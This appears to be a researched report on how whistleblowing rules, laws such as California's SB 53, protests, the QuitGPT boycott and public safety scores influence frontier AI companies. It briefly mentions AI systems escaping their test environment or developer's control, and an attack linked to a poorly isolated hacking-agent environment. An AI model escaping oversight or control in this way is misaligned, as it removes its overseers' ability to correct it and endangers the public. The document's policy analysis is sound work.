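The letter did not bring about the anonymous line, which opened two months earlier, or the end of the exit terms. OpenAI conceded least on the last request, which would have required it to give up the most control.

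William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving the Superalignment team, tried to make that request easier to accept. His *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. An employee could reveal that managers had overruled a failed safety test without helping anyone build the model. The distinction is harder to apply to some warnings, such as a precise account of how a model escaped its test environment, which would alert the public but might also help an attacker.

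The exit terms also raised a legal question, because American companies may not use confidentiality agreements to discourage staff from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that whistleblowers from OpenAI had filed a complaint with the SEC, and that a letter to its chair dated 1 July 2024 asked it to enforce that rule. The agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before they raised concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). The SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome.

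### Publishing the rules

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questions how much of the three-page policy was public relations, since OpenAI published it after the row over its exit agreements, and staff reports went through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company.

On 30 July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, began a campaign to get the other companies to follow, with support from WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing groups. AIWI's *AI Companies* asked each company to publish at least its policy, and preferably also figures on how many reports it receives and what happens to the people who make them. One company, which AIWI has not named, answered with a cease-and-desist letter.

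Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy covers only breaches of the company's safety framework and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies. Reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had still not published complete policies.

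In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its Raising Concerns Policy with a much fuller, thirteen-page version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, but OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them.

AIWI seems too generous in crediting Anthropic with acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. Anthropic published its policy five months into AIWI's own campaign and two weeks before a new California law on the subject took effect. But the law did not require publication, and Google and xAI had signed the same European code as Anthropic without publishing their policies. The campaign probably helped with Anthropic, which was already willing to publish, but had little visible effect on the other companies in its first six months.

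Publishing a whistleblowing policy mainly lets staff and outsiders find its weak points, and doesn't necessarily mean the policy is better. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies and gave Google an average of 4.9 and OpenAI 4.8, though OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible and Google only 2.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. A report of misconduct can lead to an investigation, with interviews and a finding. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. An employee who thinks those leaders have all the facts and are still being reckless may learn only that the review has ended. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)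 found no route of appeal.

### California's law

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives different rights to two groups of employees, as set out in the act and the state's older labour law.

| | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law, and any violation of law | Any violation of law, including SB 53 |
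| To whom | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the same group with authority to act. For violations of law, any government agency | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act |
| What they must believe | They need reasonable cause to believe the report, not proof | The same |

To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

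SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework or make materially misleading statements about it, so any employee who reports such a breach to the authorities is protected. This may be the most useful part of the law for staff, because it lets them enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports and responses with directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The court can temporarily halt the retaliation and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

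The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the law. Large developers have revenue above $500 million, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter them. An employee's own lawsuit is the greater threat.

Early drafts of the bill protected contractors and board members, but the legislature removed that protection in early September 2025, shortly before passing the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared for their trade secrets and that wider protection would invite more unfair use. The newspaper also reported that the law protects staff who warn of harm before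 it occurs only if they predict a catastrophe. This understates the law's protection, because an employee can also report that a company has violated its safety framework before anyone gets hurt.

New York already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 bars retaliation against staff who in good faith disclose violations of it. METR (2026) notes that this provision does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may cover disclosures to the press.

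Senator Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who discloses that chatbots are contributing to users' psychotic episodes. This disclosure would probably not meet California's definition of catastrophe, but the federal bill would protect it because the bill covers reports of any substantial and specific danger to public health. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Whistleblower Network News was still asking readers to sign a petition for it.

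### Europe's rules and a "healthy risk culture"

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects more people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants who report breaches of EU law. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. This is close to what the June 2024 letter asked for. However, METR notes that the enforceable protections apply to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, so they do little for staff in San Francisco. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online tool for confidential reports.

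The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most laws by addressing safety culture directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of this include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, keeping channels open for concerns, and giving risk staff independence and incentives to estimate risks correctly. Companies should also tell workers about the whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliate against those who report serious risks to the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not, so it must show in another way that it complies with the underlying law.

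The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, but "healthy" is hard to enforce. Some of the examples are easy to check, such as whether every worker received this year's notice. For the rest, the office could ask about past decisions, as the nuclear inspectors do. It could request every objection that safety staff raised to a launch in the past year, with the name of the person who decided and the reason given. It could also read the bonus criteria for risk staff to see whether anyone earns more when a model ships on time.

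Retaliation is harder to detect, because it may consist of a dull assignment or a missed promotion. One respondent in AIWI's survey of insiders expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The office could compare the careers of people who reported concerns with those of similar colleagues, but the numbers would be small. If 12 per cent of staff normally leave each year, then in a group of ten people who reported concerns, three or more would leave within a year by chance about one time in nine. Inspectors would need several years of figures, or interviews with the people who left.

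### What protection leaves out

The largest gap in California's protections concerns conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had noticed in June 2026 that the test environment for hacking agents was poorly isolated. The attack on Hugging Face that followed was serious, but it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Unless the engineer had reasonable cause to fear something far worse, or evidence that OpenAI was breaking its own framework, a report to the attorney general might have had no protection, and a cautious person would probably not have reported the problem outside the company.

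Even a protected report may achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. When engineers reported sleeping operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, they went to an agency with the power to close it, and the agency did so within a week. California has no such agency for an AI researcher with equally good evidence of a danger that breaks no law.

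*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) lists further gaps in legal protection that especially matter for safety staff. Their job is to find dangers, so in some states an employer can argue that a warning was routine work and not a protected disclosure. Foreign employees who lose their job may also lose the right to stay in the United States. Whistleblower laws seldom mention equity, which makes up roughly half the pay of engineers at Anthropic, though courts would probably let a wronged employee recover it. OpenAI exploited the same dependence on equity in its old exit terms.

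When OpenAI (2026) published its new policy, it wrote that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The company has a fair case, since staff cannot always judge which details would help a thief or a hostile government. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have used this argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower provisions.

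The argument is much stronger against leaks to the press than against reports to a government. SB 53 exempts staff reports from California's public records law and requires officials to weigh trade secrets before sharing the reports, so an employee can warn the state without informing a competitor. Even Ganz and Koch, who want wider protection, do not recommend that American laws protect disclosure to the public, because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. This leaves unsolved the hardest case, in which both the company and the authorities ignore a warning. The reported dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 over an alleged leak may also deter staff from going to the press.

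### Whether anyone uses the channels

Outsiders cannot yet tell how much staff use the new channels. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on staff reports every year, starting in 2027. AIWI's campaigners found no major AI company that published its own figures. A 2024 study of about 70 large Dutch companies found that 54 per cent did. Anthropic has shared some information informally with METR and has promised to monitor its system.

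Older cases suggest that employees try internal channels before going elsewhere. AIWI found this pattern in its study of six named whistleblowers in AI. One of them, Shane Jones, warned that a Microsoft image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features.

Lawyers for whistleblowers nevertheless advise caution about internal channels. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's programme for financial whistleblowers showing that about 75 per cent of people who received awards had first reported internally, compared with 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so the gap does not prove that internal reports are more dangerous. But a confidential report to a regulator makes it harder for a company to identify the whistleblower and retaliate. The Supreme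 Court has also ruled that the main federal law for financial whistleblowers does not protect employees from retaliation if they report only internally.

If the first California figures show few reports, that could mean that staff see little danger or that they do not trust the channel. One respondent in AIWI's survey did not know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. What James Reason calls a reporting culture requires people to believe that reporting is safe and worthwhile, and a count of reports cannot measure that belief. The share of reports made anonymously would be more informative, because employees who trust their managers have less reason to hide their names.

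## Protests, open letters and boycotts against AI companies

Most outside critics of an AI company lack the inside evidence that employees can offer when they report a danger, so they try to embarrass the company or take away its customers. In 2025 and 2026 campaigners used an open letter, hunger strikes and a boycott against Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. After the letter Google disclosed more about its testing, and during the boycott OpenAI agreed to reword a contract. Neither company withdrew a model, and the hunger strikers got none of what they had asked for.

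### How often boycotts work in other industries

The usual benchmark for boycott success comes from Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37 per cent) gave in to the boycotters' demands, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. King's follow-up study covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies over the same years, and about 25 per cent succeeded, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The two studies probably counted different sets of companies. Most boycotts failed in both studies, and the real failure rate is likely to be higher because newspapers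 never mention many announced boycotts.

Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention. Attention had more effect if the company's reputation had already declined, but an earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that executives worry more about their company's reputation than about lost revenue. Investors seem to worry too, since the follow-up study found that a target's share price fell by about half a per cent after the announcement, and by a further 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage.

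Customers are harder to influence. *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (University of Iowa, 2026) describes research on store visits and card spending at more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020. After bad publicity about a retailer's social or environmental conduct, stores often lost less than one visit a day, and in almost every case visits returned to normal within six weeks. These shoppers were reacting to news, not necessarily to an organised boycott, but a company reading the study would be tempted to wait. In *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, King also suggests that companies might do better to "wait it out" now that so many boycotts compete for attention.

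Counting immediate concessions may miss slower effects. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. Activists launched 210 boycotts against them, and 22.4 per cent won a concession. Companies that were challenged often were also more likely to create a board committee on social responsibility or start publishing a report on the subject, mainly to defend themselves. But the committees gave directors a duty to look into complaints, and the reports gave critics more information to use. Companies that took these steps became more willing to accept later proposals from activist shareholders than similar companies that did not.

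Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) uses Nike as its main example. The company denied for years that it was responsible for conditions in the factories that made its shoes. After protests on university campuses, it adopted a code of conduct for those factories in 1999 and began auditing them. In 2001 it created a board committee and published its first social responsibility report. So a change that exists only on paper is worth recording, even though it may take years to affect anything else.

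A study of campaigns by Greenpeace and similar groups, summarised in Colorado State University's *Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns*, found that firms that had already adapted to activists were harder to influence the next time. It also found that campaigns tended to fail when activists kept changing their message or used tactics that were too aggressive or too passive.

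### Google's missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models in the world, without a report on its safety. Google and other companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in the assessment.

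The dates below come mainly from TIME and from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. A model card is a document describing how a developer built and tested a model.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, with no safety report |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental" |
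| 9 April | Fortune reported that the document was missing |
| 16 April | Google published a short model card, 22 days after the release |
| 28 April | Google expanded the card to 17 pages and mentioned outside testers without naming them |
| Late June | Google published a longer technical report |
| 30 June | PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 29 August | PauseAI published a letter from 60 British lawmakers |

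Google explained that it released experimental models in a limited way, collected feedback, and published a model card when the finished product came out. But TIME points out that the company had already offered this model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. In the expanded card, which came out after people had been using the model for a month, Google reported "significant" improvements in areas including hacking but judged that they were not yet dangerous.

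Press coverage probably led Google to publish the first model card sooner. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) had drawn attention to the omission one week earlier. The June protest can't have prompted the longer report, because Google had said in May that it would publish one.

At that protest, campaigners held a mock trial outside the company's office. One of them told Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, that AI was going to "kill you and your kids". But in *The Google DeepMind Protest*, PauseAI asked only that Google keep its existing promises by having outsiders test its models before release and publishing the results.

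PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of Parliament to gather signatures for a letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested the model for each release, with the dates of their tests.

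Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, quotes its statement that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers. Google also named three private testers to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said the institute had received the model only after its release.

The letter very likely caused this small concession, since Google had declined to answer the same question from Fortune in April. The concession also strengthened the critics' argument, because Google had promised to assess risks before deployment, yet the British government's testers saw the model only after the public did. But the commitments called for outside evaluation only "as appropriate", so Google could still say that it had kept its word.

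Google documented its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, sooner, publishing a model card on the day of release, 18 November 2025. In its launch announcement, Google said that the UK AI Security Institute had received early access, and it named the same three private testers. Within three months, Google appeared to have done much of what the lawmakers wanted.

Two other explanations are possible. Google may have been preparing for SB 53, a law California had passed in September, which from January 2026 would require developers to publish a report of this kind by the time they released a new frontier model. It may also have been following its existing rule. It had published the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day it relabelled the model from "experimental" to "preview", and Gemini 3 Pro was a preview from the start. The letter may have helped, but there is no good way to separate its effect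 from the law's.

Most of the changes were to paperwork. Early access for the government's testers is a more substantial change, because any faults they find can be fixed before the model is released. Google did not withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro during the dispute, and the lawmakers had not asked it to.

### The hunger strikes

Days after the letter, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Reichstadter, who leads the group Stop AI, called on the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and to repair the harm they had done. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, soon started a second strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined him on the third day, according to Dazed.

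The two strikes had different aims. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing frontier AI at once, whatever its competitors did. According to Particle News, Trazzi asked Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would release no new frontier models if rival companies made the same promise. Hassabis would have given up little by agreeing, since the promise would bind nobody until the other companies joined.

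Reichstadter was still fasting in the middle of September and reportedly went on for about a month. Trazzi reportedly stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet after about two weeks. Neither company immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. Neither made the commitment the strikers wanted, or changed its documents or products because of the strikes. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before the end of September, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

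The main reason is probably the size of the demand. The lawmakers had asked Google to publish information it already had, while Reichstadter asked Anthropic to give up its business. The strikers' supporters also had no obvious way to penalize the companies for ignoring the strikers.

A year later, Hassabis and Altman backed Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, which was similar to what Trazzi had proposed. But a year is a long gap, and the events of that summer are enough to explain the call without the strike. The strikers addressed staff as well as managers, so they may have influenced some of the employees who walked past them each morning, but there would be little evidence of that.

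### The Pentagon dispute and the boycott of ChatGPT

The largest campaign began with a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI "for all lawful purposes", a phrase SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* quotes from an official's remarks to Axios. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Amodei said "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request", according to Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*.

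The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports. This was also outside pressure, but it pushed the company towards weaker limits. Anthropic kept its limits and lost a deal worth up to $200 million, one of the clearer cases of leaders giving something up for a principle. The principle, though, concerned how a customer may use AI, not how safely Anthropic builds it.

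OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours, agreeing on 27 February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Reed (2026), in *'Don't Support Bootlickers'*, quotes Altman's assurance that the deal had "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance" and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But QuitGPT, a group organising a boycott, said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2026) that OpenAI had agreed to "any lawful purpose", including killer robots and mass surveillance.

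Both descriptions could be partly true. A contract can permit every lawful use and also state that the law forbids some kinds of surveillance. The protection then depends on how government lawyers interpret the law and whether the law changes. Anthropic had wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses.

QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and on 3 March demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters. Employees of OpenAI and Google had also signed an open letter urging their companies to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. The boycotters objected to OpenAI's military contract and, according to the Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises*, to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a political fund aligned with President Trump.

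#### How many users left

Campaigners and analytics firms published several figures, and none of them says how many customers OpenAI lost.

QuitGPT first claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. According to Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal* (2026), this included people who cancelled a subscription, shared a message on social media or signed up on the group's website. The claim soon rose to 2.5 million. This total is the least reliable of the figures, because it comes from the campaign itself and counts sharing a post the same as cancelling a subscription. Someone who did all three may also be counted more than once.

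Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295 per cent in one day, according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*. This is better evidence because the firm had no part in the campaign, but the percentage is hard to interpret without the normal uninstall rate. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, a 295 per cent jump would raise that to about four in a thousand. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a web browser.

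Anthropic gained from the boycott. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the Claude app had reached the top of Apple's chart, and Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'* cites data from another analytics firm, Appfigures, showing that Claude had passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads. However, downloads count new users, many of whom may have kept ChatGPT too.

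The effect may have lasted longer than the six weeks typical of retailers. Feedbagel's news summary *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were 132 per cent higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, and 413 per cent higher in May. But uninstalls also rise as an app gains users, and something more recent may have caused the larger increase in May. If the boycott reduced demand, demand had recovered by September, when OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan.

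A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, so about 830,000 subscribers would have to leave for a year to cost OpenAI the $200 million that the Pentagon deal might bring in. That is about a third of the 2.5 million people QuitGPT claimed. If only one in ten of those people was a paying customer who left for a year, the loss would be $60 million. OpenAI could have afforded that, but during the first weekend it could not know how far the boycott would spread.

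#### What changed in the contract

On Monday 2 March, three days after the announcement, Altman said that OpenAI was amending the contract. He admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The new terms would explicitly prohibit surveillance of people in the United States. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services under the deal without a further change to the contract.

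The short gap and Altman's admission make it very likely that the criticism caused this. The case also fits King's findings, because coverage was heavy and OpenAI's reputation had already suffered, for instance in 2024, when it reversed its exit agreements after another week of bad press. Unlike most boycotters, ChatGPT's users could switch within minutes to a similar product from the company whose stand they admired. Users, journalists and OpenAI's own staff all objected over the same few days, so nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to the users.

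OpenAI's concessions were mostly changes in wording. Altman had said from the start that the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance, so the amendment made an existing assurance firmer. The exclusion of intelligence agencies goes further because it restricts who may use the models, but OpenAI and the government can remove it with another amendment. Outsiders can't see how anyone uses a model on a classified network, so they have to trust both parties to keep to the terms. OpenAI kept the contract, although many of the boycotters wanted it to give the contract up, as Anthropic had done.

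### Whether pressure punishes the wrong companies

Campaigners don't always target the worst offender. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are nearby, in London. When the letter came out, Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Reichstadter likewise fasted outside Anthropic, the company that talks most about the dangers of AI.

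Outside pressure could do harm. If critics mostly attack companies for breaking promises, such as by publishing a safety report later than promised, executives may learn to make fewer promises, because a company that promised nothing can't be accused of breaking its word. And if pressure slows down only the companies willing to listen, customers and researchers may move to companies that ignore it.

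Research on other industries supports part of this objection. In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists most often target the companies that have been most receptive to them and the companies that have resisted hardest, because receptive companies look like easy wins and resistant ones readily anger people. Companies that neither give in nor fight back get the least attention. In the data from the 2015 paper, which also covers 300 large firms, resistant companies faced the most boycotts and neutral ones the fewest. An AI company might conclude that it should say as little as possible about safety, which would be bad for everyone else.

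Users who left OpenAI in the ChatGPT boycott could reward a rival for behaving as they wished. A protest outside Anthropic's offices doesn't reward any company, and it can make a careful company's position harder without improving any other company's.

Campaigners reply that a standard set at one company can spread to the rest. PauseAI argued before its protest that if companies could ignore their commitments while the risks were low, nobody would be able to hold them to account later. In earlier cases, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses after the press exposed OpenAI's.

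Campaigns against caged eggs show the reach and limits of such spreading. Many American food companies promised years ago to buy only cage-free eggs. The Humane League (2026), an animal welfare group, found that most of the manufacturers it reviewed had kept the promise, but some had deleted their policies and others had stopped reporting their progress. Anyone could check these promises because they had deadlines and a target of 100 per cent. Google's commitments in Seoul had no deadline for publishing a safety report, so the lawmakers' request for a timetable was sensible.

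Companies are less likely to adopt a standard when it is expensive. Publishing a model card costs a company very little, while refusing a military contract can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's refusal did not lead other companies to refuse. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours, and Google has also taken a Pentagon AI contract, over the objections of some employees. OpenAI adopted a weaker version of Anthropic's limits, and made them explicit in its terms only under pressure from a boycott.

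Miller concludes that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and wants regulation instead. A law answers the objection better than any campaign can, because it puts the same burden on all companies, whether or not they respond to pressure. SB 53 now requires both xAI and Google to publish safety reports on their new frontier models, without protesters having to choose which company to target. Where no law applies, published scores that rate every company on the same questions can at least spread attention more evenly.

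## Public safety scores and whether companies respond

Several organisations score AI companies on safety and publish the results. They ask mostly the same questions about every company in each round, so their scores are the closest thing to a measure of how companies respond to outside pressure. But a score can also change because the questions, the graders or the list of companies are different from the previous round.

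The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these scores, with a panel of experts grading safety practices in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' written safety promises for the French nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

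| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | Framework evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | July 2026, 9 companies | December 2025, 13 companies | December 2025, 12 companies |
| Criteria | 37 indicators in six domains | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria |
| Evidence | Public material and a company survey | Developers' reports and public material | The published frameworks only |
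| Highest score | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Cohere, 8% |

### How much developers disclose

The Stanford team checks, for example, whether a developer discloses the sources of its training data, the computing power it used and how it enforces its rules for users. The developer earns a point for each criterion it meets. The average score was 37 points in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. Six companies appeared in all three rounds.

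| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Average of every company in the round | 37.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 its team searched for public information, but in 2024 it asked developers to submit reports, and 14 agreed. The average score rose by 21 points. The eight developers scored in both years improved by 19 points on average, so the change in which companies were scored explains only about 2 points of the rise. Most of the rise came from the new procedure, in which each developer disclosed information on an average of about 17 indicators that had not been public before.

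Companies released the information for the index, which is good evidence that a score can change what they do. The effect was much larger for small developers than for large ones. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the list of developers changed. The average for the nine developers in both the 2024 and 2025 rounds dropped from 55 to 49, which accounts for about 6 of the 17 points. The other 11 came from the change in the list. The five developers that left had averaged 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22. The 2024 round covered only developers that agreed to take part, which favoured the more open ones.

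The team also changed the indicators in 2025, adding questions about how developers acquire data and monitor the use of their models. Harder questions may explain some of the remaining 6 points, but they can't explain why IBM rose from 64 to 95 while Meta fell from 60 to 31. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 45 in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that frontier companies "are disclosing less". That seems right for the biggest companies, but the headline average exaggerates the decline across the industry.

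The index's researchers suggest that large companies score in the middle because a very low score would embarrass them, while a very high one would gain them little.

### Grades for safety in general

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence for the Safety Index from company documents, press reports, test results and a 35-question survey that companies may answer. Seven outside experts then grade the companies, each in the domains that expert knows best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

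The institute campaigns on AI risk, and it chooses both the experts and the evidence. It says it picked panel members without conflicts of interest. But one member founded Encode, which co-sponsored California's SB 53, and the panel grades companies partly on how they respond to such laws.

The table shows the six companies that have been in every round.

| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
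|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The early improvement is weak evidence that companies responded to the scores, because the institute reworked its indicators after the first round. The last two rounds are easier to compare because they share 35 indicators. The two new indicators, on military use and on how companies handle serious incidents, are both in the current harms domain.

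Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03 points. If all seven experts grade a domain and one lowers a company's grade from C+ to C, the company's overall score falls by about 0.007. Four such changes would be enough to produce OpenAI's drop, and the 2026 panel had one new member.

Anthropic's result is more troubling because its grade for safety frameworks rose even though, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause training. The grade went from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a B-, while one reviewer wrote that dropping the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts credited Anthropic's detailed thresholds, its plans for outside reviews and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. A company can apparently drop its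 most demanding promise and still improve its grade by describing its other commitments more fully.

The 2026 reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. Axios covered this retreat under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three earlier rounds of grades had not prevented it, though nobody knows what the companies would have done without the grades.

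Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people, remains the weakest domain. No company scored above a D+ in it in 2026.

### What earns points for risk culture

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results.

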